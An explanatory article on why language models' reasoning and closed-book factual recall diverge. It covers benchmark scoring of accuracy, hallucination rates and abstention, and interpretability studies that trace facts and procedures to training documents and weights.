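# Why strong reasoning and reliable factual recall come apart in language models

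## What reasoning and factual recall are, and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use it for two different jobs, working out answers and supplying facts. A reader who has never been asked which two whole numbers add up to 20 and multiply to 91 can find 7 and 13 by trial, then check the answer with simple arithmetic. The same reader can't work out a stranger's birthday from the question, or tell from a proposed date alone that it is wrong, so they have to know the date already or look it up.

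In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Models can also fail on questions whose answers anyone could work out. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, in ten trials the same model answered two or three, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

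Reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that transform information, whether the question supplied that information or the model recalled it. Factual recall means correctly producing a stored fact when asked, without outside sources. Arbitrary facts, of which birthdays are the standard example, follow no pattern and cannot be worked out from other facts. Many of the facts in the tests below are also long-tail facts, which appear rarely in a model's training text. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

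### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation a little more likely. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for any facts the model retains in these parameters.

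A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on worked examples, such as problems with their solutions, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries a problem many times, a scoring procedure rates its attempts, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics and code, the score can come from automatically checking the final answer, for example by running the program the model wrote. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

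Thinking, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model generates for itself before its final answer. Each new word depends on everything already written, so the model can use intermediate results in later steps. OpenAI reports in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to think at length before they respond, and that through this training they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

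### Tests of reasoning, and tests that mix

Reasoning tests typically use hard problems with short answers that a program can check. One source is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so random guesses are rarely right. For code, LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems from programming-contest sites, which lowers the risk that a model saw the solutions in training. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, has run both tests. Solving these problems requires knowledge of standard theorems and programming techniques, but few names or dates.

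GPQA is harder to classify, but it is best treated as a reasoning test that also requires a good deal of knowledge. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not answer them. Developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% of GPQA questions right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. The non-experts' low score suggests that looking things up is not enough, but the experts also had years of remembered chemistry or physics, so their advantage may not have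 come from reasoning alone.

MMLU, for years among the most quoted tests, measures both abilities together. It is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, where one question may require a definition and the next a calculation. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 questions with ten options each and requires more reasoning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that neither MMLU-Pro nor GPQA has an "I don't know" option. A lucky guess on either test therefore looks the same as knowledge.

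Scale Labs, which built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, intended its 2,500 very hard questions to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. Readers cannot tell from a single score which ability produced it. The revised version, HLE-Diamond, partly solves this problem by scoring 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions separately (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two leading models scored the same on the reasoning half but eight points apart on the knowledge half.

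### Closed-book fact tests

A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone, with no documents in the prompt and no search. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that models score almost perfectly on the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* when they can use tools. A closed-book score therefore measures memory and is a poor guide to how well a model can answer with a search engine.

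Haas and colleagues started from SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test's 4,326 questions were assembled. One annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and a second answered it without seeing the first one's answer. The question was kept only if their answers matched. It also had to be difficult enough that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno.

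Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, after a third annotator answered a sample of 1,000. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, found more to correct. The test had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example, and nearly a third of all its answers were dates. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and allowed a margin of error on many numerical answers, which left 1,000 questions. By their count, 3.7% of these may need reasoning and 7.3% need more than one step, so the new version is a fairly pure test of recall. The average score was almost the same on both versions. The corrections made the test easier, but the team had also kept the hardest questions.

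OpenAI's PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses only questions whose answers are supported by Wikipedia. A model that fails one of these questions was probably trained on the fact but either did not retain it or could not produce it.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests professional knowledge rather than trivia. An automated question writer drew its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models are instructed to make clear when they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. SimpleQA grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially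 correct, for a reply such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8. The question writer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, which Jackson and colleagues concede could favour models of the same family. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Most of these test-makers deliberately excluded easy questions. A model that scores 50% on SimpleQA has missed half of a set of questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong, so the score doesn't mean the model has lost half of everything it read.

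### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

On a fact test a model can be right, be wrong or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the number of right answers as a share of all questions. The error share is the number of wrong answers, again as a share of all questions. The hallucination rate, in the definition that Jackson and colleagues use, has a smaller denominator: wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It captures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one when it could have admitted ignorance. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, and runs from −100 to 100. If A is accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then:

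error share = H × (1 − A)

net score = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why all of these measures are needed. In spring 2026 it had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, and the newsletter karozieminski, which singled out the figure, correctly warned that it is not a share of all answers. GPT-5.5 therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of 43%), and its net score was 57 minus 37, or 20.

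Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%. By the formulas above, it must have answered about 46% of the questions correctly and about 20% wrongly.

| Measure (rounded) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 46% |
| Error share | 37% | 20% |
| Abstentions and partial answers | 6% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 36% |
| Net score | 20 | 26 |

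Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.5 on correct answers but had the higher net score, because it declined to answer roughly a third of the questions. This ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. With a penalty of half a point, GPT-5.5 would lead by nearly three points, and at about two-thirds of a point the two models would tie. Wei and colleagues had suggested that each user set the penalty to suit the purpose, and someone writing a pub quiz would reasonably choose a different penalty from someone checking drug doses.

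A low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 1%. A model that refused every question would get a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. On the leaderboard, a different model ranks first for each of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score.

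Sources also differ in which fraction they call the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the error share. The OpenAI system card seems to do the same, giving the model o3 an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51% on SimpleQA. These figures add up to 100%, and Haas and colleagues found that o3 attempted more than 99% of the questions in their corrected version of the test. By the Artificial Analysis definition, o3's rate would therefore be close to 100%. Comparing its published 51% with the 86% for GPT-5.5 would misleadingly suggest that the newer model is much worse at declining questions it can't answer, when o3 hardly ever declined any.

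To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some indication of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on three-quarters of the questions where it states 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer and, separately, by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer recurred. The models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high.

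### What "coming apart" can mean

Scores of 90% in mathematics and 50% on obscure facts do not alone show a gap between a model's reasoning and its recall, because test-writers decide how hard to make each test. The claim that reasoning and recall diverge can mean four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

- **Different rankings across models.** One model beats another at reasoning and loses to it on facts. Jackson and colleagues found something of the sort in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's general Intelligence Index and badly on AA-Omniscience, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. The comparison is rough, since that index covers much besides reasoning and the net score rewards caution as well as knowledge.
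- **Different response to size.** Adding parameters may help one ability more than the other. Among models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues saw accuracy on facts rise clearly with parameter count, while larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. To compare recall with reasoning, one needs a curve for each.
- **Different response to training.** A round of reinforcement learning on mathematics might lift contest scores and leave recall where it was, or damage it. Showing this takes the same model before and after.
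- **Different parts of the network.** Recall and reasoning may depend on different parameters, so that disabling some of them harms one ability and spares the other. Leaderboards have little to say about this. Two abilities with separate machinery could still rise together for years if developers kept improving both.

Outside the tests, most tasks need both abilities. A lawyer who asks whether a claim is out of time needs the limitation period, the relevant dates and an argument that connects them. Even searching draws on memory, because a model that does not understand an acronym will search for it badly, as Jackson and colleagues note. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model can reach the answer, 30 years, by recalling their birth dates and subtracting. If it has Terry's birth year wrong,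 it can subtract correctly and still get the wrong answer, and checking the subtraction will not reveal the error.

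## How far apart the two abilities are in current models

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test of professional knowledge, allows the broadest comparison of recall across models. Artificial Analysis had run it on 86 models by October 2026 and also scores many of them on reasoning and coding. The test covers six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of American wages.

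Their automated question writer revised or dropped its weaker drafts. For example, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case, because many cases deal with that subject. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on knowing one particular web page. The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. Fewer than 2% of the questions rely on information that first became public in 2025, so a model with slightly older training data was at little disadvantage.

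### The first results, November 2025

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5, at its high thinking setting, and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. The error shares and approximate net scores in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

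| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

The models differ both in how many questions they answer correctly and in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model. But of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to four out of five, while Haiku did so for about one in four. Haiku therefore had the better net score despite having far fewer correct answers. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall because it gave wrong answers less often than the two models that answered slightly more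 questions correctly.

GPT-5 was among the ten most accurate models even at its minimal thinking setting, so it could recall many of these facts with almost no reasoning. Knowledge also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, so the overall ranking could mislead someone choosing a model for laboratory work.

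### How the fact scores compare with a general index

Jackson and colleagues then compared each model's net score with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests of mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and other skills. They concluded that general intelligence did not reliably predict strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Like gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2 did well on the index but badly on facts. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than newer, generally more capable models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

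This is good evidence that capable models can be unreliable about facts, but weaker evidence that they know less. Llama 3.1 405B was in the lower-accuracy half of the models tested, but its net score was high because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest. Jackson and colleagues noted when they announced the test that Kimi K2 Thinking had one of the highest accuracies among models with downloadable weights. Kimi is the better reasoner of the two and knew more facts, but its net score was lower than Llama's because it guessed more.

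The general index was also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since it included MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and knowledge raises scores on both. A handful of exceptions cannot show how closely the two scores correlate across all 36 models.

Repeating the comparison today is also problematic because Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, the fact test, to the general index in version 4.0, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. In the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, avoiding hallucination another 5%, and HLE-Diamond, the revised Humanity's Last Exam, 10%. A model that improves only at recall now also scores higher on the index, so the index and the fact test will agree more than they would if they were independent.

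### Version 1.1, a year later

By November 2026 the scores were much higher. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience v1.1 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

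The formulas relating these measures give the figures that the leaderboard's headlines leave out:

- **Gemini 4 Carbon** must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. On the rest it abstained or gave a partial answer.
- **Claude Fable 5.1** must have answered about 22% wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%.
- **Gemini 4 Argon** must have answered fewer than half correctly, because with so few errors a higher accuracy would have put it in the top three for net score.

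The model that knew the most therefore still guessed on about two-thirds of the questions it could not answer correctly. Excluding partial answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's attempts was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Fable 5.1 also gave nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon. If the scoring deducted half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, the two models would score almost the same.

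These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the questions changed. In version 1.1 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, a tenth of the original test, which developers could have used to train models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. When it ran models on both versions, their net scores averaged 2 points lower on the new one. The median drop was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost much more than the rest. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also updated several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly.

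A difference of two or three points between a version 1 score and a version 1.1 score is therefore not meaningful. A rise from 4.8 to 54 is still meaningful, because the new questions lowered scores on average and the grading changes were small. Claude Opus 4.7 had also reached 26 on the original version by spring 2026.

Both gaps narrowed over the year. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leaders at each date, the share of right answers rose by about 23 points and the share of wrong answers fell by about 27, so slightly more than half of the improvement in net score came from fewer errors. Fable 5.1 gave 32 more right answers per hundred questions than Claude 4.1 Opus but only 9 fewer wrong ones, so most of its gain was in knowledge. Google's models changed the most. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, and a year later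 Google's models had the two lowest rates in the ranking. Reluctance to guess can evidently change quickly between generations, and it doesn't always increase as fast as knowledge.

### Reasoning and knowledge questions from the same exam

Net scores and general indices both mix several things. HLE-Diamond gives a cleaner comparison because its reasoning and knowledge questions come from the same exam and Artificial Analysis tests models on both halves under the same conditions, with written answers, one attempt and no tools.

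In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models were Claude Opus 5.5, with 68% overall, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 64%. Artificial Analysis found that their whole difference lay in the knowledge questions:

| Model, October 2026 | Reasoning half | Knowledge half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 28 points |

The differences in the last column depend on how hard the exam's writers made the facts and the puzzles, so they do not show that either model is worse at recall than at reasoning. The comparison between the two rows is more informative because, with 500 questions in each half, two equally knowledgeable models would rarely score eight points apart by chance.

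GPT-6 Astra does better on other reasoning tests. On the hardest 40 problems of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it scored 72% against 61% for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Opus 5.5 leads on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond. This would be expected if reasoning and recall were partly separate, but the 11-point lead on CritPt amounts to only four or five problems, and models could run code while solving them. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, yet it still misses half of HLE-Diamond's knowledge questions.

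Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but came third on HLE-Diamond, with 60% overall, behind both of these models. This may be partly because half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning. The two exams also test different knowledge. AA-Omniscience concentrates on professional fields, while HLE-Diamond covers a range of academic subjects and includes 272 questions with images. A model may have learned some kinds of knowledge better than others, as the differences between domains in 2025 also suggest.

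### The case that the gap is closing

A serious objection is that this account exaggerates small differences, since the models that lead the reasoning tests now broadly lead the fact tests too. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the general index, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience v1.1, and only Carbon later overtook it on AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on facts, is also among the strongest at other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* places Fable 5.1 second overall on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and ahead of Astra in software engineering.

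In late 2026, the same few models lead on both reasoning and factual recall, which would be unlikely if the two abilities were fundamentally at odds. Someone choosing among these models no longer has to accept, as was common a year earlier, that a capable model might give more wrong answers than right ones.

That argument works against the strong claim that improving a model's reasoning makes its factual knowledge worse, which the leaderboards don't support. But the same leaderboard results would also appear if a few companies were spending heavily on both abilities at once. A company that trains a larger model on more text, and then trains it harder on mathematics, will get better scores on both kinds of test whether or not one ability helps the other.

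The agreement is also partly a result of how the general index is calculated. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on that index by one point, 58 to 57. HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth of the index, and Opus 5.5 scored four points higher on it, entirely because of knowledge questions. That difference accounts for about 0.4 points of the overall lead.

Rankings on general indices can reverse with the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 in September, while Lee put Astra two points above Fable on Epoch AI's index and reported a record score for Astra in mathematics. The two indices use different tests and scales, so only the order of the models is comparable, not the size of the gap. A reader who knows only that a model is "the most capable" on some index cannot tell whether it leads in mathematics or in factual recall.

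The two abilities seem less closely linked in models below the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex computer work done through typed commands, which was the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis measured. But it scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain that gap, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was also 27 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the physics problems.

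### Getting easy questions right every time

Nearly all of these scores measure whether a model answered correctly on a particular attempt, and a model that is right once may be wrong the next time. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score hardly changed. But the net score could stay steady even if a model got different questions right on each run.

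Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts, with and without pictures, that most people would find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. Like the makers of the fact tests, the team chose questions that models had struggled with. They built each family from a prompt that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

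The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They passed every family of related versions when one success was enough, but an average of 86% when they had to succeed consistently across versions and repeated runs. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. At the other extreme, one model passed nearly 99% of families by the lenient standard and 18.6% by the strict one.

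Humanity's First Exam does not measure recall. The coffee mugs are in the picture and the rules of arithmetic are common knowledge, so a wrong answer seldom means the model lacks an obscure fact. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra thinking helped much less than it did on text and symbols. The exam is still relevant to recall because it shows that a model can fail on one attempt at something it is plainly able to do. Finding out whether the same is true of stored facts requires asking each closed-book question repeatedly and in several wordings. Until someone does that for Fable 5.1, we won't know how many of the answers behind its 68%, which comes from a single run, it could produce every time.

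## How facts and reasoning procedures are learned and stored

A language model learns both facts and methods by predicting the next word. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, may appear in only a few training documents, while subtraction appears in a great many, with different numbers each time, and practice on one example can help with the others. If this difference explains part of the gap between recall and reasoning, factual answers should depend on a few specific documents, and calculations on many documents that use the same method.

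### Tracing answers back to training documents

The direct way to test this would be to remove a document, train the whole model again and see how its answers changed. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of document x on an answer = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, and f is the log probability that the model gives the answer. The gradient, ∇, measures how a quantity changes when each parameter moves slightly. H describes the curvature of the average training error, meaning how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A document has a high score if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a model with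 billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the technique to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, ranging from the height of Mount Everest to the year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered three kinds of simple mathematics that the models usually got right: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The team estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced each answer, including any written steps.

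Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions. This kind of correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Similar wording doesn't explain the difference, because control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation. Individual documents also usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

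Ruis and colleagues next searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found it for 7.4% with the smaller model and none with the larger one. Documents outside the top 500 contained the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so these results were in the training data but apparently had little influence on the models' answers.

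The documents that influenced reasoning answers often showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included at least one that explained the method in code or formulas. Mathematics and code were prominent among the sources for reasoning, and Wikipedia and trivia sites among those for factual answers.

The results fit the idea that models learn general procedures, but they cover only three easy mathematical tasks. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training text and may have missed rare documents on which the reasoning depended heavily. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant. Unexpectedly, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. The researchers suggest that a model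 may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though the difference could be noise.

### Checking the method by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions against retraining, using small GPT-2-style models. To remove a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted the sentences that named both Warsaw and Poland, and those that named only one if that name was not too common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. If the second model didn't know the fact, the deleted sentences had evidently taught it, and a good influence function should rank them highly.

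At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact. When a method close to the one Ruis and colleagues used ranked sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one half and 19% named both.

Influence functions can miss documents that state a fact, so the 55% and 30% that Ruis and colleagues reported may be too low. Influence functions were much better at finding examples of some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top ten correct, so they may also overstate how much models rely on widely repeated patterns. It isn't clear how much of this applies to models as large as Cohere's.

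The retraining also showed that a model can get some facts right without seeing the sentences that state them. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text supported. The second model, trained without the relevant sentences, still got about 400 of these right. The deletions may have missed some mentions, but models can also guess from related information. For example, a model could guess from a Polish surname that someone was born in Poland, but it could not guess their birthday that way. Guessing was also easier because the model only had to rank a list of possible answers.

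### Removing memorised text from the weights

If language models learn facts and procedures from different kinds of evidence, the two may also depend on different parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each word. The parameters form large grids of numbers called weight matrices.

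*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the weights behind memorised text in OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. Like influence functions, the method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises when weights change. Changing part of a weight matrix that many kinds of text depend on raises the average error sharply. Changing a part that matters for only one memorised passage strongly affects that passage but barely affects the average. Low average curvature can therefore reveal weights that the model uses for only a narrow range of text.

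The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. For each feed-forward weight matrix, record the signals going in and the error gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions in which the signals vary and the main directions in which the gradients vary. Pair each signal direction with each gradient direction to split the matrix into components. If μ and λ measure the strength of the two directions, the curvature of the component is approximately λ × μ.
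3. Rank the components by curvature and keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total.
4. Set the remaining components to zero in three late layers, numbers 23 to 25 of 32, and test the edited model.

The ranking did not require a list of memorised passages, although the team used such passages to choose which layers to edit. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

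| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Fact questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book fact questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The team gave the model questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The model answered much better with the page, so the edit had mainly damaged its access to stored facts, not its ability to understand the questions.

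Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. The model has probably read the name of a country's largest city in many contexts, which may tie that fact to more widely used weights.

The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The logic scores above 100% are not proof of better reasoning. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model correctly evaluates a logical expression that the original got wrong, but its working also contains errors and it reaches the right answer by luck.

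### Why arithmetic falls with the facts

Arithmetic performance fell further than closed-book factual recall, even though arithmetic usually counts as reasoning and logic survived. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but then added the three numbers and got 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

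Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot decide between them. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them using precise machinery that few other tasks need. Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the intermediate results had little influence on the arithmetic, which is slight evidence against memorisation, but they studied different models.

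On either explanation, the edit separated narrowly used weights from widely shared ones. Rare facts and exact sums rely more on the narrowly used weights, while logic and reading comprehension rely more on the shared ones, so this division does not match the one between recall and reasoning. A model could therefore plan a solution well and still get a sum wrong, for much the same reason that it can understand a question about a company without knowing who runs it.

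Results on arithmetic differ in larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. They wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) contributed to the right answer. For each task, they then replaced the activity of the most important 0.1% of neurons with the activity those neurons would have had on the other problem in the pair.

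This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Arithmetic, logic and code all belonged to the formal domain and shared many of their important neurons. OLMo-2, by contrast, could still do logic tasks after an edit that damaged its arithmetic.

The two results are compatible because each neuron's behaviour depends on many weights. An edit could remove the fine adjustments needed for exact sums and leave the same neurons able to handle logic. Differences in model size could also matter. Han and colleagues found selective effects from disabling specialised parts in all six models, which is strong evidence that such parts exist. But none of their four domains was factual recall, so their experiment can't show whether it has its own specialised parts.

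### Separate layers and heads

Several studies from 2025 suggest that language models recall facts in their lower layers and reason in their higher ones. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) reached this conclusion in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* by comparing the activity in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, when they answered the same questions immediately and after written reasoning. The activity was similar in the lower layers and differed more in the higher layers.

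A simpler explanation is that the two prompts called for different outputs. One required an immediate single-letter answer, while the other asked for a long, structured discussion. Later layers are closer to the output, so one would expect them to differ when the model is about to write something different. Yang and colleagues also did not disable any part of the model in this comparison, so it cannot show which layers either ability needs.

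In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed individual middle or deep layers from models in two families. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell sharply. Those layers are clearly important for mathematics, but this doesn't show that they are specialized for reasoning, because Merullo and colleagues damaged factual recall by editing late layers too. Recalling a fact probably takes several stages, with later layers helping to turn stored information into an answer.

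Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, ran the experiment that seems most decisive. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active in one kind of task, then disabled them:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
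| Random parts, as a control | −2% | −2% |

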